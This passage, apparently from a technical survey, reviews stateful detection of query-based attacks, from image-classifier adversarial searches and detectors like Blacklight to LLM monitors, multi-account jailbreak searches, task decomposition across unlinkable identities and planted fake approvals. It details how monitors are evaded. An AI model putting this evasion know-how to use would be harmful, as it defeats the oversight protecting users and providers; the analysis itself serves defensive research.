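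Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, report that the first label-only attack, the Boundary attack, originally needed over 100,000 queries, and that later ones cut this by a factor of ten to a thousand. They compared several label-only attacks on ImageNet, a collection of larger photos. In their comparison, a query counts as flagged if the classifier gives it the label that the attacker is trying to escape.

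| Attack | Limit on the change | Median queries | Of which flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Overall size | 9,731 | 51% |
| Boundary | Overall size | 4,555 | 84% |
| Sign-OPT | Overall size | 2,873 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | Overall size | 1,752 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | Largest change to any pixel | 3,591 | 50% |
| RayS | Largest change to any pixel | 328 | 74% |

The counts depend heavily on how small the change has to be, so only attacks under the same limit are comparable.

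An attacker with a surrogate model can make adversarial examples without querying the target. Chen and colleagues made adversarial examples on one classifier and tested them on a target classifier trained on the same pictures. The untargeted examples raised the target's error rate from 8% to between 59% and 74%, and the targeted ones worked 19% of the time. They then trained the target on adversarial examples from several other models. Its error rate on the untargeted attacks fell to 14–16%, about the same as its new error rate on ordinary pictures, and targeted success fell to 1%.

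A hybrid attack combined the two approaches by training a small surrogate model on the target's replies to images resembling the original. It took 8,192 queries and succeeded only 14% of the time, even when any wrong label counted as success.

### Remembering earlier queries

An attacker who searches for an adversarial example sends many pictures that are nearly the same. Stateful detection looks for this pattern. The version that Chen and colleagues built works as follows:

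1. A neural network reduces each picture to 256 numbers, which serve as a fingerprint. Slightly altered copies of a picture get similar fingerprints.
2. The detector stores the fingerprint under the user's account.
3. When a new query arrives, the detector calculates its average distance to the 50 most similar fingerprints in the store.
4. If the average is below a threshold, the provider closes the account.

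The detector's threshold was set to flag 0.1% of ordinary training pictures. For each successful attack, it caught NES 6,377 times and the Boundary attack 288 times, so an attacker would have needed about one account per detection.

Both figures amount to one detection every 51 queries, the fastest rate possible because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. In effect, each account had a budget of 50 similar pictures, while people who sent unrelated pictures rarely noticed a limit.

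However, an attacker with enough accounts could still finish the search. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares each query with those from all accounts and rejects matches instead of banning anyone. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, cuts the picture into overlapping segments and converts each segment into a hash, a code that doesn't reveal the original. It keeps 50 hashes per picture and rejects a query that shares too many with an earlier one.

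Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries and flagged over 90% of their queries. The Boundary attack took longer to detect, up to 40 queries on average. Li and colleagues report that the earlier detector flagged under 2% of attack queries, but that detector clears its memory after each detection, so it can never flag more than one query in 51. More importantly, attackers who continued after detection succeeded 78–100% of the time against the earlier detector and never against Blacklight.

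### How the attackers adapted

Chen and colleagues had already tried to beat their own detector with "query blinding", in which the attacker disguises each picture, for example by changing its brightness, so that the queries look unrelated but the labels remain informative. The attack worked 55% of the time with brightness changes and set off 264 detections per success. The best disguise, from a specially trained neural network, worked 76% of the time with 97 detections per success. Blinding also did little against Blacklight, because a disguise strong enough to fool the detector usually spoils the information the attacker needs.

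Feng and colleagues developed better attacks that learn from the detector's decisions, since each acceptance or rejection reveals something about its threshold. The attacks estimate roughly how different queries must be to get through, keep them just different enough, and replace any that are still rejected. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector is in use.

They tested this on Blacklight, on PIHA, which also fingerprints pictures, and on IIoT-SDA, which looks for malware by treating program files as pictures. These are success rates for some of the strongest attacks, with up to 100,000 queries each:

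| Defense | Data | Attack | Ordinary version | With blinding | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | NES | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Blacklight | ImageNet | NES | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| PIHA | CIFAR-10 | Square | 29% | 35% | 99% |
| PIHA | ImageNet | SurFree | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| IIoT-SDA | Malware | HopSkipJump | 0% | 1% | 100% |

Some attacks improved less. For example, the adaptive Boundary attack succeeded only 38% of the time against Blacklight on ImageNet. But an attacker needs only one method that works, and the extra queries were cheap. Against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, NES needed about 1,540 queries instead of 900, which would add less than a dollar at the prices of commercial image services. The largest extra cost was about $18.

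Breaking the fourth defense, Chen and colleagues' own, didn't require an adaptive attack. Ordinary attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time when the attacker spread them over 2 to 21 accounts. The detector still caught them about once every 50 queries, but the attacks now needed far fewer queries in total. Some of these tests were also easier than the 2019 ones because the attacker saw scores or accepted any wrong label. HopSkipJump had neither advantage and still needed only 21 accounts.

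When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight's threshold stricter, its false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack they tried still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

A defender could instead try to hide the detector's verdicts. Feng and colleagues considered answering suspicious queries with random labels, but an attacker might recognize the randomness, and a wrong label on an unaltered picture already counts as a success for the attacker. Chen and colleagues calculated the effect of delaying account bans. An attacker who probes the detector could learn about 5.6 bits from each banned account. If the provider delays each ban until the account's query count reaches the next power of two, the attacker could learn at most 4.4 bits per account, but a direct attack might then need only half as many accounts.

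### Detection and false alarms

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tried to prove how much a detector of this kind can achieve. They began with a simple detector that rounds every pixel value and flags a query only if the result exactly matches an earlier one. Let D be the detection rate, f the false-positive rate, and q the chance that a slightly altered copy still rounds to the same values when the original sits as far as possible from any rounding boundary. Then

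D ≤ q + (1 − q)·f.

The printed version of the bound is much weaker because the last step of the proof mistakenly uses the chance that every value changes instead of the chance that at least one does. The corrected bound shows how easily exact matching fails. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. If each has a 0.1% chance of rounding differently, the chance that none of them changes (q) is about 4.6%, and a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can catch at most 4.7% of the altered copies.

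Practical detectors accept approximate matches, and Hooda and colleagues proved a second bound for these. Let δ be the random change that the attacker makes, M the average distance between two natural pictures, and K_U and K_L the most and the least by which fingerprinting can stretch a distance. Then

D ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) · M/(1 − f)).

To keep false positives rare, a detector must set its distance threshold low enough that it doesn't match unrelated pictures. It will therefore miss any change large enough to exceed that threshold.

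This bound is correct but loose. It stays close to 100% unless the attacker's changes are about as large as the difference between two unrelated pictures, and real attacks make much smaller changes. Lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% also barely changes the bound.

The experiments by Hooda and colleagues are more convincing. They varied the thresholds of Blacklight and PIHA, using up to a million images from each of two datasets. Detection and false positives always rose together, and when the attacker made larger changes, the defender had to accept more false positives for the same detection rate.

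But larger changes also gave the attacker a poorer estimate of which direction to move in. The theorem offered for this is false as stated. It implies that the estimate is almost always accurate when the changes are tiny, but under the theorem's own definitions the estimate shrinks to zero. The measurements do support the claim, so a detector can slow down even an attacker who evades it.

### Later repairs

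Natural pictures are sometimes very similar. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, treated each frame of 100 videos of faces as a query. Blacklight wrongly flagged 32% of the frames and PIHA 24%.

Their own system flagged 0.23%. It links each query to the most similar earlier one, gradually building a network of related queries. An attacker repeatedly tries several variations and then continues from one of them, which produces a large, orderly cluster. The system looks for such clusters, so keeping each pair of queries just below a similarity threshold no longer hides the attack.

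Feng and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded 4% of the time on average against this system, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. Detection took about 20 queries. The system did worst on CIFAR-10, where two attacks succeeded 18% and 20% of the time because they sometimes finished within ten queries. These attacks were designed to get past a similarity threshold, so an attacker who knew about the clusters might do better.

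*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) proposed another way to tell an attack from a video. Once the system has found a group of similar queries, it checks how the classifier's probability for the first picture's label changes over time. In an attack, the probability tends to drift because each query builds on earlier replies. In the paper's surveillance camera example, the probability varied without any trend.

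The system detected 98–100% of the attack queries, with false-positive rates of 0–9%. The paper defines this rate inconsistently, and the 9% may be a share of flags rather than of harmless queries. On the same mixture, which included camera stills, Blacklight detected 83–100% with its standard settings but had false-positive rates of 21–49%. Retuning it eliminated the false positives but reduced detection to 42–73%.

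The evidence that the system withstands adaptive attackers is weaker. Lee and colleagues tried two of Feng and colleagues' attacks on 20 pictures from each collection, against only the first stage of the defense, and none succeeded within 50,000 queries. But in the same test the attacks also failed completely against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98%, so the attacks were probably weaker in this test than in the original one.

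### When only flagged queries are expensive

Most of this research counts every query equally. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to upload thousands of harmless pictures but lose an account after a few flagged ones. They propose the cost

Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where the Qs are numbers of queries, c₀ is the basic cost of a query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flag.

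An attacker can often reduce the number of flagged queries by making more unflagged ones. Suppose there are 1,000 small steps between a picture that passes the filter and one that doesn't, and the attacker wants to find where the verdict changes. Repeatedly halving the interval takes about 10 queries, around five of them flagged. Moving one step at a time from the picture that passes produces only one flag but may take 1,000 queries. Taking large steps until the first flag, then small steps from the last point that passed, takes at most about 63 queries and produces two flags.

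This is a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking, which gives the paper its title. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned existing attacks along these lines and reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Against a commercial nudity filter, the new version of RayS needed 79 flagged queries, compared with 172 for the original.

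The change can reverse the ranking of attacks. OPT uses the most total queries of any attack in the table above, but its redesigned version draws fewer flags than the ordinary versions of Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump. The number of extra unflagged queries varies widely. The redesigned RayS sends two to three times as many total queries as the ordinary version, whereas the redesigned HopSkipJump sends 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries to cut its flags by less than half.

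Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that trading extra queries for fewer flags at a rate as steep as HopSkipJump's saves money only if a flag costs about 1,000 times as much as an ordinary query. If accounts cost $1 and close at the tenth flag, each flag costs 10 cents. That is 200 times the 0.05 cents that UK AISI paid per query, so the ordinary HopSkipJump would be cheaper. If accounts cost $30, the ratio is 6,000 and the redesigned version would be cheaper.

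A rate limit also makes it harder to avoid flags by sending more harmless queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives the example of an attack on the social network X that draws 100 flags and sends a million unflagged queries. At ten violations per account, the attacker would lose 10 accounts to the flags. But X allows each account 2,400 posts a day, so an attacker who opens new accounts instead of waiting would need about 400 to send the unflagged queries. The paper's own attacks take both kinds of query into account. When a flagged query counted 100 or 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one, the paper's improved way of choosing a direction typically found image changes about 40% smaller for the same weighted total of queries.

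### From pictures to prompts

The economics of flagging queries applies fairly directly to language models, as does the danger of testing a detector only on attackers who ignore its verdicts. Blacklight had a perfect detection record until an attacker used its rejections as feedback, and monitors that link prompts will face the same kind of attacker. They will also have to handle legitimate prompts that are as similar as video frames, such as thousands that a company builds from one template.

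Similarity between queries is a less reliable sign of an attack with prompts than with images. Someone making an adversarial example has to stay close to one particular picture, so the queries resemble one another. Chen and colleagues note that if any mistake would do, an attacker could send random, unrelated pictures to a classifier that is right 92% of the time and expect an error after about 13. A jailbreaker falls between these two cases, because the harmful request stays the same but the wording around it can change completely.

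Detection is easier when an attack has to preserve most of the original text. According to Feng and colleagues, Blacklight's developers reported perfect detection of TextFooler, which tries to make a classifier misjudge film reviews by replacing words with synonyms.

Prompts also can't be changed in the tiny, continuous steps that image attacks rely on. There is usually no prompt halfway between two others, as there always is with images, and changing one word can change the whole meaning. Salmani and colleagues expect this to make their search method hard to adapt to jailbreaks. Gradual searches are still possible, as UK AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers showed.

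A written answer can reveal much more than an image classifier's label, so it usually helps the attacker more. A label chosen from ten possibilities carries at most 3.3 bits of information, and one chosen from 1,000 carries at most 10. An attacker who learns more from each reply may succeed before the detectors have seen enough queries to respond. Chen and colleagues' version compares each query with 50 earlier ones, and both of the later repairs wait for about 15 related queries. Some jailbreak programs usually succeed against small open models within ten queries.

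## Can defenders link attempts across accounts and conversations?

Suppose an attacker would trigger 300 flags before finding a working prompt. If the provider closes accounts at the tenth flag, an attacker with one account loses it long before finding the prompt. But if the attacker spreads the search evenly over 100 accounts, each collects three flags and none closes. To stop this attacker, the provider has to recognise that the accounts belong together and combine their flag counts.

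A wrong link also does harm, because it makes honest customers share an attacker's flags.

### Payments, addresses and timing

Anthropic identified the distillation campaigns through payment, network and timing clues, with help from other companies that had seen the same groups on their platforms. It now shares technical indicators with other AI labs and cloud providers. Moonshot's accounts were harder to recognise as one operation because they included several types and reached Claude by different routes.

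An attacker can buy separate payment cards and addresses, but timing is harder to disguise. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies the software that distributes a campaign's requests over its accounts. Suppose eight copies of a program take turns using 40 accounts, and each copy waits for an answer before sending its next request. At most eight accounts are then busy at once, and the number hardly changes. With 40 unrelated customers, the number would vary much more. Khilar divides the variance of the total number of busy accounts by the sum of the individual accounts' variances. The result is about 1 for unrelated accounts and lower for accounts that take turns.

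Timing worked best for extending an existing list of campaign accounts. When another alarm had already identified a fifth of a campaign's accounts, the method ranked the rest within 20 minutes, with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks above a randomly chosen unrelated one. At 0.92, an average campaign account ranks below 8% of the unrelated accounts, or 240 out of 3,000, so a provider would have to investigate before banning anyone. A company that spreads its work over several accounts produces the same pattern as a campaign.

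The search for groups of rotating accounts planted in real traffic failed without a starting list. Random delays of up to 30 seconds didn't hide the rotation, but attackers could avoid being linked by giving each copy of the program its own permanent account. This didn't reduce their throughput when rate limits were loose, but it cut throughput to 55–61% when limits were tight and the attacker could run few copies at once. A tight rate limit can therefore make linking easier, because it gives attackers a reason to rotate accounts.

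Khilar's work concerns distillation. A jailbreaker's account would probably close much sooner and leave far fewer timestamps to analyse.

### Similar prompts within one session

Defenders can also look for links in the content of queries. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for near-duplicates of prompts the model has already refused, which suggest that someone is searching for a jailbreak. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) converts each query in a batch into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and tests whether the batch as a whole differs statistically from past harmless traffic. This can reveal an attack in the combined traffic of many users, but the provider still has to identify which of them is responsible.

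*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a detector for a related problem, the theft of the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. AdvGuard first evaluates each query separately, then links it to the most similar earlier query in the session, much as one of the later image detectors does. Once a linked group reaches 30 queries and is statistically unusual, a neural network analyzes the pattern of links and may block the rest of the session.

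In tests that mixed attack queries with harmless ones, AdvGuard caught 91–100% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. Against two adaptive attacks on four small or older models, it reduced exact recovery of the hidden instructions from 73–95% of cases to 1% or less.

An attacker who needs fewer than 30 queries faces only AdvGuard's first check, which caught 69% of attack queries when the researchers tested it alone on conversations. AdvGuard keeps a separate history for each session, and the researchers excluded attackers who use several accounts. They argue that spreading an attack out would require more queries, but they didn't measure how many more.

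Even within one conversation, a monitor can miss an attack whose turns all look harmless. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a sequential monitor, which reviews the conversation after every turn and can stop it. They ran 6,000 four-turn conversations on six open models, splitting each harmful goal into steps that looked harmless. The monitor missed 2,220 of the 2,526 successful jailbreaks (88%) and flagged 523 of the other 3,474 conversations (15%).

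Pratap and colleagues call those other conversations clean, but they appear to have been failed attacks, so some of the flags may have been justified. Still, the monitor flagged a smaller share of the successful attacks (12%) than of the others (15%), so it was useless for telling them apart. It added up evidence from each turn, and polite turns contained almost none.

The audit is weaker evidence against sequential monitors in general. The original design didn't specify how to add up the evidence, so Pratap and colleagues chose a rule themselves. Half the conversations were scored by a simple keyword scorer and half by a language model, and the published figures combine the two. The monitor's developers had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark, where the individual steps were more suspicious.

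### A monitor that compares accounts

An attacker can also give each harmless-looking step to a different account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to target thirty organisations. They divided the work into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic recognised the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

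The researchers built a similar attack for testing. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, knew the goal and passed disguised pieces of the work to several copies of GPT-5.2. The weaker model solved none of ten difficult security exercises alone, but about 37% with this help. A standard monitor, which sees one conversation at a time, caught this attack only a fifth as often as it caught an attack that kept all the pieces in one conversation.

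Their stateful monitor handles each new request as follows:

1. A small language model reads the request with the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model converts the same text into an embedding.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters, which are groups of similar conversations from all accounts. The request joins the nearest cluster or, if none is close enough, starts a new one.
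4. The cluster keeps a list of its suspicious conversations, without duplicates and with the highest scores first.
5. The system escalates the request if its own score is high, or if the highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a threshold.
6. After escalation, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether to allow the request.

For example, suppose the threshold is 1.8 and four accounts each ask for one part of a break-in. Each request scores 0.5, too low to trigger a review by itself, but together they score 2.0, so the fourth request triggers one.

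Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations and compared the two monitors:

| Harmless conversations per hostile one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its requests, even a late one. The stateful monitor also reacted sooner. In one comparison with 100 times as much harmless traffic, the measured time to detection fell from 37.2 hostile steps to 25.4. Part of this gain comes from catching more campaigns, because a missed campaign counts at its full length. About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the standard monitor, because few requests reach the stateful monitor's last step.

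According to Brown and colleagues, the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't show this clearly, since the gap is about as large at 100 to 1 as at 10 to 1, but both monitors catch fewer campaigns at 100 to 1. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is also modest. Refusing 1.47% of the 27,200 harmless conversations means 400 mistakes, so even if the monitor had flagged all 272 hostile conversations, only about 40% of its flags would have been correct.

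Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that renaming files or changing the vocabulary could split one attack across several clusters. The final version therefore checks a set of related clusters for each request. Some attackers tried to deceive the model in the last step by planting fake approvals in their conversations. The monitor caught 82% of those sessions.

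The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, although the researchers hadn't designed it for them. The attackers kept reusing variants of the same prompts, even after switching user identities. The monitor flagged jailbreaks more often when it had processed more related text from other sessions, while more text from the same conversation stopped helping after a few thousand tokens. A jailbreaker who opens a new account but keeps refining the same prompt can therefore still be recognisable. How well this works on a busy service is uncertain, because the attackers could work in isolated copies of the system, away from other users' traffic.

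### Why most flags can be wrong

On a real service, hostile conversations may be much rarer than one in 100. Suppose 100 in a million are hostile, and a monitor catches 80% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It correctly flags 80 conversations and wrongly flags about 5,000, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct.

At the 1.47% false-positive rate from Brown and colleagues' test, a million harmless conversations would produce about 14,700 false flags, and fewer than 1% of all flags could be correct. Catching every hostile conversation would raise that share to just under 2%. Without that improvement in detection, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.008%, or about one harmless conversation in 12,500, for half the flags to be correct.

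This problem is hard to see in tests that contain many attacks. Nayan and colleagues describe a mix of nine harmless queries to one attack. In that mix, about three-quarters of the flags would be correct even at their highest false-positive rate, 3.4%. (Their combined scores for precision and recall imply a higher share, so the actual mix may have contained more attacks.) If only one query in 10,000 were an attack, about 0.3% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

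A second check can help a lot. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, both checks will flag 64 hostile and about 25 harmless conversations, so 72% of the remaining flags will be correct. In practice, the two checks will make some of the same mistakes. A penetration tester's questions may look suspicious to both, and linking the tester's conversations will make them look more suspicious.

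How much a false flag matters depends on what the provider does with it. Another model could read 5,000 extra conversations cheaply, but a person who spent five minutes on each would need more than 400 hours. Closing the accounts automatically would lock out thousands of honest users to stop 80 hostile conversations.

A larger share of bans is correct when attackers run many accounts. Khilar cites a provider's report that its classifiers ban tens of thousands of distillation accounts with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If a service had ten million honest accounts and 25,000 fraudulent ones, a detector that caught every fraudulent account with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would also ban 10,000 honest customers, so about 70% of its bans would be correct.

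### Accounts that nobody can link

Brown and colleagues' monitor groups conversations by topic, but unrelated users often ask about the same topics. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what a defender can achieve when the attacker can always send a request from an identity that the service can't link to the others.

Suppose three accounts each ask for a different piece of code. Each piece is harmless by itself, but together they make a hacking tool. The accounts may belong to one attacker, who will combine the pieces on a private computer, or to three unrelated programmers. If the service sees the same requests, accounts and times in both cases, any rule will treat the attacker and the programmers alike.

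The defender can still stop the attack by refusing one of the pieces to everyone. Sun and colleagues proved how much this costs when the attacker gets one attempt at each piece and the accounts offer no clue. Across a set of harmful tasks, the lowest success rate that a defender can guarantee for the attacker's best task is

max{0, 1 − B/D}.

B is the average number of harmless requests that the defender is willing to refuse. D is the number it would have to refuse in order to stop every task by blocking the piece of each task that the fewest honest users ask for. For example, if there is one task and ten honest users ask for its least popular piece, D is 10. A defender willing to refuse one harmless request on average can then stop the attack only 10% of the time. The formula applies even if the defender has unlimited computing power and knows exactly what each request provides.

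The defender does much better if honest requests for a piece keep coming from familiar accounts while the attacker uses new ones, because it can then refuse the new accounts and serve everyone else.

To test this, Sun and colleagues generated programming tasks for cyberattacks and kept 91 that commercial models refused as a whole, that the attacker's own model couldn't complete alone, and whose pieces the target service answered when asked separately. They also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. In this collection D is 1,998, so stopping every task means refusing 17.5% of the harmless requests. If the defender can refuse at most 1% of them, the formula gives the attacker a success rate of 94%. If the honest users have familiar accounts, the defender can stop every task by refusing about 0.8% of the harmless requests.

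The researchers then tested ten policies, including one with no defense and one that knew exactly which piece each request provided. A policy could refuse at most 1% of the matched harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. These are some of the results when the attacker had one attempt at each piece:

| Policy | Attack success | Matched harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 0% |
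| Adapted version of Brown and colleagues' monitor | 100% | 0% |
| Model judging a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Filter based on word patterns | 94.6% | 1.3% |
| Exact knowledge of pieces, one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% |

All ten policies either exceeded a cap or stopped almost no attacks. On eleven more task families that the defenses hadn't seen, the policies that stayed within both caps let at least 99% of attacks succeed.

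The adapted monitor's result is weak evidence about the original. At the threshold the researchers chose in advance, the adapted monitor refused nothing, and it saw only the requests, whereas the original also follows what an agent does. Four of the model-based judges read only the first 400 characters of each request, and in the harmless requests the actual question almost always came later. The policy with exact knowledge had none of these limitations and still had to refuse 22.3% of the matched harmless requests.

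### Why retries favour the attacker

The favourable result for honest users with familiar accounts holds only if the attacker gives up after a refusal. Under the 1% cap, the lowest attack success rate a defender can achieve is zero when the attacker tries each piece once, 37% with two attempts per piece, and 92% with sixteen.

To stop an attacker who will try sixteen times, the defender has to refuse all sixteen attempts. Honest users whose requests look the same will also retry, and their extra refusals use up the cap. This part of the result depends on the cap counting refused requests. If the cap instead limited the share of honest users who never get an answer, the formula would give the same success rate for any number of retries.

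The attacker also learns more from a decision than the defender does. When the service allows a request, the attacker gets the missing piece and learns which wording and account worked. The defender can't tell whether a refused request came from an attacker or a legitimate programmer, so it can't use its own decisions to improve.

Sun and colleagues tested this with Thompson sampling, a standard method that tries several options and gradually favours those that have worked. Each option combined a wording, an account and an amount of harmless padding, and the attacker saw only whether the service allowed each request. The median success rate was 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who stuck to one combination. In another test, set up to favour the defender, attackers succeeded against the word-pattern filter about 9% of the time with one attempt and 99% of the time when allowed a single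 retry.

### Split-up tasks and jailbreak searches

Sun and colleagues' attacker completes each task with two to six requests that the service would normally answer, so it doesn't have to search for a prompt that works. Account prices offer little protection because an attack would cost at most $180 before retries, even with a new $30 account for every request.

In a jailbreak search, by contrast, the attacker may send hundreds or thousands of requests for the same forbidden material, and the model or a filter rejects most of them. Few honest users send anything similar, so D is small and refusing a whole cluster of such requests does little harm. The main exceptions are people such as biologists and security researchers, whose legitimate questions can resemble the attacker's.

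The impossibility result therefore does not rule out linking the attempts in a long search, especially if new accounts are expensive. Sun and colleagues list reliable links between identities, payments and rate limits among the ways around it. Brown and colleagues' finding about reused variants suggests that defenders can sometimes link attempts by their similar wording.

Once the search is over, however, the attacker can send the finished prompt from a new account. A stateful monitor can recognise the prompt only if it still has a record of the search or has recorded a similar prompt from someone else. If the attacker searched on another system and is the first to use the prompt, the monitor has nothing to compare it with.

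## What did antivirus signatures achieve?

Antivirus companies have struggled for decades with attacks they have no record of. They still use signatures against malware (malicious software), although attackers have found many ways to evade them.

### From file hashes to rules

The narrowest signature is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's entire contents, so identical files have the same hash. Antivirus software can look up a hash almost instantly and will practically never mistake a harmless file for a listed one. But an attacker can evade this signature by changing one unimportant byte, which gives the file a different hash.

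A byte pattern matches any file that contains a particular sequence of bytes, so one pattern can cover many files. If bytes were random, a given 20-byte sequence would turn up about once in 10^48 positions. But real programs share a lot of code, so an analyst has to pick a sequence that harmless programs don't contain. Rules, often written in a language called YARA, combine several conditions. For example, a rule might flag any Windows program under 500 kilobytes that contains two of three listed patterns.

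Signatures can also describe a file's structure. VirusTotal, a website that runs uploaded files through up to 70 antivirus engines, calculates a hash from properties such as a file's size, its sections and the outside functions it uses. Slightly altered copies often share this hash. In *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (2022), Van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues used the hash to group 235 million files. In 29,000 of the groups, several engines had flagged most of the files. Those groups also contained 190,000 probably malicious files that no engine had flagged.

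### How malware changes its form

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a decoder, a small routine that restores the program when it runs. Each new encryption key changes the file's bytes, so a pattern from the original code no longer matches. The decoder itself must be readable by the processor, so antivirus companies can write signatures for it instead.

Polymorphic malware therefore varies the decoder as well. Metamorphic malware is harder to program but doesn't need a decoder, because it rewrites its own instructions into others with the same effect, for instance by adding 1 twice instead of adding 2.

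Antivirus companies responded by letting malware unpack itself. *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* (Li, Roundy and colleagues, 2017) describes emulators that run a suspicious file in an imitation of Windows until it has restored its original code, which the antivirus program can then examine. Some packers are too elaborate for emulators to handle, but if only criminals use a packer, the traces it leaves are enough to identify the file as malware.

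### Why no virus detector can be perfect

Cohen (1987) proved in *Computer Viruses* that no program can always tell correctly whether another program is a virus. He defined a virus as a program that can infect others by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself.

Suppose somebody has written a perfect detector, D. An attacker can then write a program V that contains D and runs it on V itself:

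- If D answers that V is a virus, V does nothing. It infects no other program, so it isn't a virus and D was wrong.
- If D answers that V is not a virus, V infects other programs, so D was wrong again.

D gives a wrong answer about V in either case, so a perfect detector can't exist. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable.

The proof rules out only a detector that always answers and is never wrong. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and misses. He also pointed out that a particular virus is easy to detect. His example virus began with the line 1234567, so a program could refuse to run any file that began that way. An attacker could get around this check by changing the line to 123456.

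Even detecting one particular virus can be impossible without errors if the virus rewrites itself. Such a virus could put a randomly chosen program into each new copy. The copy runs that program on itself and spreads only if the program outputs "not this virus". For any detector a defender writes, some possible copy contains that detector, and the detector will be wrong about that copy.

Cohen also considered flagging programs that do something unusual too often. An attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it, but the virus would then spread more slowly. A rate limit on a language model slows attackers in much the same way.

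### How varied can a decoder be?

Undecidability doesn't show how hard detection is in practice. Song, Locasto and colleagues (2007), in *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode*, measured this for shellcode, short pieces of code that attackers get a vulnerable program to run. They disguised one piece of shellcode 10,000 times with each of six tools and compared the decoders, which in such attacks are typically 30 to 50 bytes long. They scored each tool by

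[(1/n) · Σ√λᵢ] × [(1 − η/n) · d],

where n is the length of the decoder in bytes, η is the number of bytes that never change, and d is the average difference between two decoders. The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the bytes' covariance matrix, and they measure how widely the decoders are spread. The researchers then divided by the score for random bytes, so a result of 1 means that the decoders are as varied as random data.

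ADMmutate scored 0.91 and CLET 0.63, while the two weakest tools scored 0.09 and 0.07. The weakest tools left long stretches of identical code in every decoder. Even CLET always left the same nine bytes, which is enough for a signature, while ADMmutate left only four, which is too few. Using ADMmutate to disguise CLET's decoder combined the strengths of both tools.

They also searched for ten-byte sequences that modify code close to themselves, as a decoder does. Within several weeks they found about two million, with no sign of running out. They concluded that signatures and statistical models probably can't cover all possible decoders.

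The paper's claim that such code "saturates" the space of possible sequences is overstated, because two million is about two in every billion billion of the 2^80 possible ten-byte sequences. The search does show that decoders can look very different from one another, which is already a serious problem for a filter that relies on a list of byte patterns.

However, the search also points to a better defense. It ran each candidate in an emulator to check whether the code modified nearby memory, and this test recognised all two million despite their different bytes. *Generic Detection of Code Injection Attacks* describes a similar detector, which runs incoming network data on an emulated processor and looks for behaviour typical of shellcode, without a signature for any particular attack.

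### New files every few hours

In late 2021, VirusTotal received an average of 1.03 million files a day that it had never seen before, according to van Liebergen and colleagues. At least one engine flagged about half of them. The researchers could assign 62% of the new files to a known malware family when they first appeared, so most were variants of existing malware.

Many malicious files appear only once. Li, Roundy and colleagues studied files on the computers of Norton antivirus customers who had agreed to share data. Of the known malware files, 75% appeared on only one machine in 2012 and 86% in 2015. A hash signature for such a file arrives too late to protect anyone else.

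Counting files exaggerates how much malware changes. Of 800 malware families, 31% used only files that appeared on a single machine, and these families produced over 80% of all single-machine malware files. Another 60% used only files that appeared on several machines. Each of those files could set off many detections, so signatures still blocked a lot of malware.

Caballero, Grier and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, measured how often criminals replaced their files. They infiltrated four services that install customers' malware on other people's computers for a fee. In August 2010, the average malware family there changed its file at least every 11 days, and the ten most common families, leaving out kits that anyone could buy, did so every 6.5 days on average. The differences were large:

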